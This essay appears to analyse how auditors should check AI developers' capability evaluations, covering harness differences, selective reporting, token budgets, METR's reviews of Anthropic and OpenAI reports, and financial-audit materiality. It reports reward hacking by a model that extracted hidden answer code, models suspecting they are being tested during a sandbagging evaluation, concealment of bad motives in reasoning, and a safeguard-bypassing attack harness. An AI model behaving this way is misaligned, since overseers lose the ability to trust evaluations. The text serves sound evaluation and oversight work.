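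Whether two harnesses should match depends on what the developer claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sets this out. To claim that a model can do something, an evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that one model outperforms another, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness or a set of standard ones. To claim that safeguards work, the evaluator should attack them as strongly as the expected attacker would.

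So an auditor should treat a score above the developer's differently from one below it. Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A higher score from an auditor with a better harness is evidence against that claim, even though the harnesses differ, while a lower score from an auditor with a worse harness is almost no evidence either way. If the developer instead claims that its model beats a rival, neither result is relevant unless the auditor tested the rival in the same way.

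### Missing tasks and favourable runs

Sometimes an evaluator can't complete a test. At its highest reasoning setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would make the score about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier.

The effect is usually smaller. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3, because of trouble with the computing environments. If a model scored 70% on those 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. The auditor can remove this uncertainty by comparing only the tasks that both sides ran, if the developer reports which ones it ran.

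Choosing among complete runs is harder to detect. In the invented case of 200 hacking tasks, the two runs disagreed on 38. If that is typical, the standard deviation of a score between runs is about 2.2 points. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score will understate the average by about 2.5 points. An auditor with a five-point tolerance would reject that report only about one time in six, and would reject an honest report about one time in ten.

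Carmakers have used the same trick. In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the fuel-economy figures for most of their 2012 and 2013 models in the United States, after the Environmental Protection Agency found that its results differed from the companies'. Most labels fell by one or two miles per gallon, and one figure for the Kia Soul fell by six. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty. The government alleged that they had chosen favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them, and had run tests in favourable conditions, such as with a tailwind.

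Many of the errors were small. An error of one mile per gallon on a car rated at 30 is about 3%, which a 5% tolerance would accept. The errors also entered early, in the measurement of drag. A carmaker measures drag by letting the car coast to a slower speed on a track, and a laboratory then uses the result to set the resistance of the rollers on which it measures fuel use. A laboratory that repeated only the roller test, using the company's drag figure, would have confirmed the overstated mileage, so the EPA had to check the drag as well.

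For AI, the equivalent check is to ask for the log of every run, including abandoned ones. Developers can also select among models. Researchers counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing on LMArena's leaderboard in one month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, but a developer that tests many versions can still release the one that happened to score best.

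### Cheating, refusals and memorised answers

Two evaluators can also get different scores from the same runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and removing credit for those lowered the estimate to about six hours, according to OpenAI's guidance.

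The range was much wider for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that it had tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
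|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | outside METR's reliable range |

None of the ways to score attempts in which the model cheated is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

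METR called none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well have been reasonable, but an auditor could not have checked it by setting a tolerance around 11.3 hours. The procedure also involves judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which to rescore. Another careful team could choose different runs.

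Refusals usually lower a score. Suppose the model in the invented case refused 20 of the 200 hacking tasks and solved 82 of the others. An auditor testing the same public version would see the same refusals and get about the same score, 41%. But if the model could have solved all 20, its score without refusals would be 51%, above the action level. The 41% may be the right number for a claim about what the public can get the model to do, but not for a claim about what the model is able to do, because a user who gets around the safeguards will have access to that ability. In its guidance, OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals.

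Contamination usually raises a score. It occurs when the tasks or answers were in the model's training data, or when the model can find them online during the test. FrontierMath prompted this worry because OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. Having the solutions doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. An auditor couldn't settle the matter by rerunning the same questions, because a model that had memorised the answers would produce them again.

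The auditor could compare the score on the 50 held-back questions with the score on the rest. But when the score is near 25%, the standard error on 50 questions is about six points, so only severe contamination would show up clearly. New questions are better, but the auditor would again be comparing two different tests. Corrections to a benchmark create the same problem. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, so an auditor using the current version can't directly check a score from 2025.

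### Copying a weak set-up

An auditor who wants a fair comparison will naturally copy the developer's settings, but this can confirm a score that is too low. Suppose the developer in the invented case let the model use at most two million tokens on each task. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word, and the number of tokens a model reads and writes is a common measure of how much work it was allowed to do.) The auditor applies the same limit and also gets 41%. The gap is zero, so the report passes any tolerance. But suppose that with 50 million tokens the model would solve 108 of the 200 tasks, or 54%. The confirmed score is then 13 points too low and on the wrong side of the action level.

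Matching scores can easily mislead in real tests. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Two evaluators who each stopped at 10 million would both have reported no completions. On AISI's cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget, as OpenAI notes in its guidance.

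Smaller hacking tasks show the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In later work, AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are likely to include the most worrying ones.

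If both sides run the weak test a hundred times, the standard error shrinks and the report looks better supported, but the scores still average out to the wrong value. An equivalence test doesn't solve this problem either. It can establish that two runs agree, but that is useful only if at least one of them measured the right thing.

Repeated tests can give matching but misleading results if the thing being tested can detect the test, as in the Volkswagen scandal. The company's diesel cars contained software that used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to work out whether the car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and cut them back on the road, so repeating the laboratory test would have given the same clean result every time. In September 2015, the EPA said that the cars emitted up to 40 times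 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

A language model may also recognise a test, even if its developer did not intend it to. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation) by letting GPT-5.5 know that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The good scores are reassuring, but the suspicion makes them weaker evidence of what the model would do outside a test. An auditor would learn more by reading the reasoning, or by making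 the test look more like ordinary use, than by repeating the same test.

### Setting a minimum level of effort

A threshold standard could regulate how much effort goes into an evaluation as well as how closely the scores agree. It could require a minimum token budget, a basic harness, or testing until the score stops rising. Each requirement would catch some weak evaluations that would pass if the standard only limited the difference between scores.

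A minimum budget is the easiest to check, but no single minimum suits every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Because the budget increases differed so much, the last column below divides the average gain by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale.

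| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
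| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A minimum of ten million tokens would be wasteful for HealthBench and too low for The Last Ones. It would also go out of date, because newer models generally make better use of large budgets. A table of minimums by type of test and length of task would work better, though someone would have to keep revising it. A leading developer could easily afford high minimums. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running 200 similar tasks ten times each would cost about $20,000.

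The more basic weakness is that token counts don't measure the quality of the set-up. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information during a long run. Without compaction, a developer could meet the minimum token budget and still get a misleadingly low score.

Requiring a standard harness would deal with some of this. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, so that no one relies only on a stripped-down interface. This is a sensible minimum, but developers may treat it as sufficient even where a better harness would reveal more. In a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that applied the same trick throughout a conversation. This attack drew harmful cyber content from the model on every type of malicious request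 that OpenAI had supplied. A standard harness alone might have missed it. Because Codex is OpenAI's product, it may also suit OpenAI's models and handicap other companies' models.

Testing until the score levels off sounds like the best rule, since it adapts to the model and the task. AISI is working towards one, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical definition to describe their curves, though they don't propose it as an audit standard. They compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

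growth = [score(full budget) − score(half budget)] / log₁₀ 2

They count the curve as nearly level if it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, doubling the budget must add less than about 0.301 points. On a 200-task test with one run per task, a single late success adds 0.5 points, so the developer would have to continue. With five runs per task, or 1,000 runs in total, each success adds 0.1 points, so the developer could have three late successes but not four.

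Many models would fail this test at any token budget a developer is likely to choose. All ten models AISI ran on its set of small hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million.

A flat curve can mislead too. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off, probably because the first had reached the limit of its ability and the second had already completed most of the steps. A score that has stopped rising with one kind of effort may also still rise with another. HealthBench scores hardly changed with more tokens, but letting models submit more than one answer raised the share of good answers by about 14 points. The study gave credit for the best answer, so part of that gain depends on someone being able to recognise it.

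OpenAI and AISI both say that a score that is still rising should count as a lower bound. A rule could therefore let the developer stop testing early if it discloses this in the report. This would be honest, but a lower bound of 41% can't by itself support a claim that the model is below an action level of 50%.

The developer could try to estimate how much more effort reaching that level would take. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Suppose a model scores 41% with 50 million tokens and gains five points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, it would reach 50% with about 63 times the budget, or 3.2 billion tokens a task. At AISI's average price, that is about $630 for each attempt. A teenager experimenting at home might not pay this, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford it. Whether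 the developer tested hard enough therefore depends on whom it was trying to guard against.

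## How reviewers reach an overall judgement of reasonableness

A holistic reviewer judges whether a developer tested hard enough and whether its results support its conclusions, which a numerical limit can't determine. The reviewer states exactly what the developer claimed, lists the evidence, looks for other explanations of the results, and asks what the developer could have known at the time. Finally, the reviewer decides whether a competent evaluator could have reached the same conclusion. No agreed standard for AI audits requires these steps, but METR's reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work include most of them.

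### Stating the claim

The reviewer needs to write down the score, the ability claim and the risk conclusion separately, and to state exactly what each one means. In the invented case, the ability claim could mean that nobody could get the model above 50% with any set-up they could afford, or only that it scores below 50% with two million tokens per task, which is much easier to support.

Real claims have the same problem. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. Part of the argument was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks. METR's *Review of the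 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Anthropic had not specified how complex the tasks had to be, and suggested defining them by length. The level of complexity matters because keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple enough for the model to manage.

METR also wanted Anthropic to make clear which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. Without this, a reviewer can find a serious fault in one test and not know whether the fault affects the conclusion.

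### What a report has to disclose

The reviewer can list the evidence only if the developer has disclosed it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the evaluator built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with humans or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still get credit if an independent body has seen the detail and vouches for it.

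*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because some criteria are alternatives, the total was 23. Eight were fully satisfied somewhere in the three reports, another eight only partially, and seven not at all. The reports satisfied fewer criteria for any individual test. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

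None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Leaving out a comparison can also change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

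Grading against a rubric still takes judgement. Two of the three researchers graded most of the tests separately, then all three discussed the grades and settled a few remaining disagreements by vote. They also invited the companies to object. They accept that reasonable people using the same rubric might disagree with some of their grades.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM grades only the reporting, not the test itself or the developer's interpretation of it. A developer could get full marks for an honest, detailed description of a badly designed test. In the invented case, a complete report would state the two-million-token limit, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the limit was too low.

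### Connecting the results to the conclusion

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong results and then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For o3, OpenAI reported four biology tests. It said the first was close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and didn't say what results would have changed that conclusion.

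Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests were decisive. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it no longer considered one biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. When it later reported that its Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on that benchmark, it omitted this warning. Checking whether the score was within a fixed tolerance would not reveal the omission, because the score may have been accurate.

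Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they elicit them poorly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies disclose too little for a systematic analysis, so they show that large errors occur but don't establish how common they are.

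This critique makes a stronger case that the reports were poorly reasoned than that the models were dangerous. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still thinks Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous hacking ability, but for the wrong reasons. One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds by arguing that current tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning needed for real work, so a high score may not mean much danger. That argument could justify Anthropic's conclusion, but a reviewer would need to ask whether Anthropic had relied on it.

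No company seems to have replied to Stein-Perlman directly, but METR asked OpenAI a similar question when reviewing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what an attacker could do with it. The retrained version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI also reported that the unmodified model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for that level.

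METR (2025) agreed to limit its recommendations to better elicitation or additional tests that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. One recommendation led OpenAI to check a biology test called ProtocolQA more carefully. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

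Another urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, so a lot depended on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, threat models, safeguards and more. It later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR counted this recommendation as only partially addressed.

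An auditor could therefore have reproduced every gpt-oss score and still not have known whether the conclusion was sound. The argument was that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and that o3 is below High. Rerunning the tests would check the first claim, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the second. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for it. A developer that describes its process as holistic should give readers more explanation than one that publishes a threshold, because they can't work out its reasons themselves.

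Anthropic has since started to lay out its arguments more fully. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes the threat model and assessment method before the evidence, and draws a separate conclusion about the training process. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report takes each type of risk in turn and considers both the total risk and the risk Anthropic adds, given that other developers exist. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of that report but had not done so.

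### Looking for other explanations

The seven-point gap in the invented case could be due to chance, a difference between the two harnesses, a mistake by the auditor, or the developer running the test several times and publishing the lowest score.

A reviewer can estimate how far the gap should raise suspicion. Suppose the reviewer starts by thinking that there is a 10% chance that the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score, and a 90% chance that it ran the test once. Given how much scores vary between runs in this example, a seven-point gap is about 3.7 times as likely if the developer chose the lowest score. The probability of selection then becomes

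(0.1 × 3.7) / (0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.29

So the gap raises the probability of selection from 10% to 29%, which justifies asking for the log of every run but not accusing the developer. If the two harnesses might also have differed by enough to cause the gap, that probability falls.

Both scores may also be too low. Suppose the logs show that 30 of the developer's 118 failures happened because the model ran out of tokens. If the model would have solved 18 of them with a higher limit, it would have reached the action level of 100 tasks. The developer's claim about ability therefore depends on what would have happened in those 30 runs, and an auditor who compared only the totals would not have known to look at them.

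METR used a checklist to look for hidden explanations in its 2025 review of Anthropic. It asked the company to confirm, for example, that training had not silently reduced a dangerous ability and that staff knew of no reason why test results would be especially misleading. One item concerned whether training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. If so, the model might have learned to hide them, and reasoning that showed none would be weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

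Rerunning a test would probably not have revealed this problem, because it was in how Anthropic had trained the model. But METR depended heavily on Anthropic's answers. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It called an issue "critical" if it was likely to affect the report's key conclusion, "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty without affecting that conclusion, and "minor" otherwise. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After METR and Anthropic had revised their documents, three significant and nine minor issues remained, and none was critical.

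METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was that the model might have learned to hide bad motives, or to recognise tests, without writing any reasoning about it. This possibility "slightly reduced" METR's confidence, which METR did not quantify. Its agreement also relied partly on Opus 4's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models, so the same evidence would support a weaker conclusion about a more capable model.

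### What was known at the time

A fair reviewer doesn't blame a developer for failing to use information that did not yet exist. OpenAI tested o3 on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later published its recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation before it was published, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences between strong models, just as it explained a change it made to ProtocolQA.

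Later evidence can also make a weak report look better. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. Its models had already done too well on most of its autonomy tests for these to rule much out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish this.

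In the survey, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not show that the chance was very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out.

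Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of these conversations. Following up only the worrying answers could only reduce their number. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had in effect counted a missing response as a "no".

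METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) reasoned similarly in March when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

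A reviewer's verdict on Anthropic's February argument depends on whether they judge the process or the outcome. The process was inadequate, but the conclusion was probably right. Someone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 cares mostly about the outcome. An auditor deciding whether Anthropic's report was reasonable should give more weight to the process, because a developer that gets the right answer from a weak survey may get the wrong answer next time.

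A developer can also be reasonable in making a claim that later looks wrong. Suppose the invented developer had tested thoroughly, and six months later somebody discovered a new kind of harness that raised the model's score to 55%. The developer should then correct its original claim, but a reviewer should not treat the correction as proof of negligence.

METR's grades mix the two questions slightly. It rated the problems with the February argument as significant rather than critical, but said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of them critical. The milder grade therefore partly reflects that outside evidence, and readers who treat it as a grade of the report alone will overestimate METR's opinion of the report.

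METR published one review of the report it first received and another that took expected corrections into account. In the second, it dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept its criticisms of the survey's design. If reviewers publish only their verdict on the corrected version, a developer can submit a careless draft, let the reviewers find the mistakes, and get credit for the result.

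### How competent the evaluator should be

Whether "a competent evaluator" could have reached a conclusion depends on which evaluator the reviewer means. Suppose most developers run a hacking test once, with a limit of about two million tokens per task. The hypothetical developer did the same, so compared with the average developer, its 41% result and its claim about ability both look reasonable.

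A leading expert would know that scores on such tasks often rise with the token budget, and would notice that 30 runs had ended because they ran out of tokens. The expert could accept 41% as the score under those settings, but not the claim that the model was below the action level. At the UK AI Security Institute's average price, running all 200 tasks once more with a 50-million-token limit would have cost only about $2,000.

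Suppose the developer then raises the limit until the score levels off at 46%. The expert might now accept the claim as well supported. A cautious regulator might not, because the evidence doesn't rule out the dangerous alternative that the true score is above the action level. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for 46% on 200 tasks is 51.8%, still above that level.

The average developer is a poor comparator when the whole industry does something badly. None of the three developers whose reports Reed and colleagues examined said what results would have changed their conclusion, so a fourth developer that left this out would match the average. Reed and colleagues also compared each report, criterion by criterion, with the best practice found in any of the three. This comparison is more demanding but still realistic, because at least one developer had already achieved each of those practices.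 However, it sets no standard for the seven criteria that no developer met.

When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the leading expert seems the most suitable standard for judging the report. A company that can build one of the world's most capable models can afford expert testing, and the people a mistake would harm usually have no say in how carefully the company tests. The cautious regulator is a better standard for deciding whether to allow a release than for deciding whether a report was reasonable, because a developer's work can be honest and competent but still leave too much uncertainty to justify a release.

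### Fixed criteria and the auditor's freedom

Reviewers can make these judgements more consistent by agreeing on criteria in advance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to grade whether a company has followed its own safety policy. The simplest is to take each commitment as written and grade it, for example, compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. If the invented developer had promised to "make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities", the reviewer would decide directly whether it had done so. This takes few resources and is easy for outsiders to understand, but two reviewers could easily disagree about what counts as a serious effort.

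Another option is to turn each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that the reviewer can check with a yes or no. For the same promise, the controls might require staff to log every run, test a version of the model that does not refuse, and investigate runs that hit the token limit. The reviewer then checks a random sample of the controls. Controls are easier to follow than a vague promise, and a failed control shows the developer what to fix. But they take time and money to design, and they can become too rigid when new risks appear. A developer could also pass all three checks and still use a harness that limits the model's performance.

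The reviewer can also grade how mature a company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues give an example of a five-level scale, from "reactive", where the company has no formal process, to "optimized". Companies often aim for the third level, where they have fully defined the process, carry it out consistently and measure its quality. The invented developer's engineers might choose a token limit by habit at the lowest level, but at the third they would follow a written method and track how often runs hit the limit. Grading maturity encourages steady improvement, but it takes substantial resources to set up and may draw attention away from a single fault that needs fixing now.

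All three approaches measure whether a company complied with its own policy. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from whether the policy is adequate. If the invented developer's policy required only one run with two million tokens, the developer could comply fully and still make an unreasonable claim, so reviewers need to check more than compliance to judge reasonableness.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, but also the freedom to depart from the company's methods. Auditors would choose their own metrics and ways of eliciting the model's abilities, and would widen the investigation if they found something worrying. They would record their reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues worry that overly rigid standards will reduce audits to box-ticking, and that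 companies will shop around for a favourable opinion if the standards are too flexible.

They also propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. A developer would then no longer gain by withholding its task-by-task results to avoid a paired test.

A favourable opinion deserves more confidence when the auditor has investigated more deeply. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

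| Level | Typical length | How the auditor checks the developer | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Runs its own tests through ordinary model access and reviews documents | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Reproduces a sample of the developer's internal evaluations and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
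| 3, high | Several years | Monitors the company continuously and can examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they did not think the top two levels were yet feasible.

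The second level combines the two approaches, since the auditor reruns some evaluations and also judges the company's reasoning and practices. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at this level to catch cherry-picked results, but that depends on how many evaluations the auditor reruns. If a developer runs 30 evaluations and three are seriously wrong, an auditor who reruns six at random has a 50% chance of including at least one of those three, and one who reruns ten has a 72% chance. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to rerun the evaluations that matter most to the conclusion, provided the developer has identified them.

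## How auditors and property valuers judge another professional's figure

An auditor who reruns a developer's tests will nearly always find some discrepancy and has to decide whether it matters. Financial auditors have long had the same problem. They usually start from a percentage when judging whether an error is material, meaning important enough to change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. English courts also use percentages when a client sues a property valuer over a figure that looks wrong. In both fields, people still disagree about how much it proves when a figure falls within the percentage limit.

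### The 5% rule of thumb

When planning an audit, the auditor sets a materiality figure for the accounts as a whole, usually starting from 5% of profit before tax. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) cites research on the manuals of the eight largest audit firms, six of which expect, suggest or require this percentage. The manuals then set a lower working limit, between 50% and 90% of the full figure, for the errors an auditor finds. If a company earns $100 million before tax, materiality is $5 million, and with a working limit of 70% the auditor can tolerate $3.5 million of known errors. The other $1.5 million allows for errors that nobody has found. An AI auditor who reruns ten of a developer's 30 evaluations would need a similar allowance for errors in the other 20.

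In *Auditing Standard 11*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, tells auditors to set a stricter limit on errors for any account in which smaller errors would influence a reasonable investor. Smaller errors might matter because of a conflict of interest, as when a company does business with its own directors.

In the late 1990s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was concerned that companies were using the 5% rule to justify leaving small but important errors in their accounts. Its staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives their interpretation of the law but is not itself a rule. In its example, a company's errors overstate its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by two cents. Because no item is wrong by more than 5%, the managers and auditor let the errors stand. The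 staff said the managers and auditor may not simply assume that such errors are immaterial. An auditor can use 5% as a first step, but relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

The staff's main reason was that materiality depends on the reader's decision as well as the size of the error. In their example, the correct earnings are about 50 cents a share and the company reports 52. The error might not matter much if analysts had forecast 45 cents, but if they had forecast 51, it would make a disappointing result look like a good one.

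The staff also worried about deliberate errors. A company that knows the limit can inflate its earnings to just below it, and the staff thought investors would want to know about this even if the amounts were small. A manager's intent is evidence that an error is material, because managers presumably misstate a figure on purpose only if they expect readers to care about it, but intent alone doesn't make the error material. The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows of a five-point tolerance and inflates its score by four points.

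### The SEC staff's nine factors and the invented case

The bulletin lists nine considerations that can make a small error material, and the staff added that the list is not exhaustive. Most have a fairly close equivalent in the invented case, where the developer reported 41% on 200 hacking tasks, the auditor got 48%, and the action level was 50%.

| What the SEC staff would ask about a small error | What an AI auditor could ask about the 41% |
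|---|---|
| Does it come from something the company can measure precisely, or from an estimate, and how imprecise is the estimate? | Did the developer miscount the solved tasks, or does the model solve different tasks on each run? |
| Does it mask a change in earnings or another trend? | If the previous model scored 40%, does the report hide a jump in ability? |
| Does it hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations? | Does it hide a score well above what forecasters expected? |
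| Does it change a loss into a profit, or the reverse? | Would the corrected score reach 50%? |
| Does it concern a part of the business that the company has called important? | Does the developer's policy single out hacking as a major danger? |
| Does it affect compliance with regulations? | Would a higher score trigger a legal duty? |
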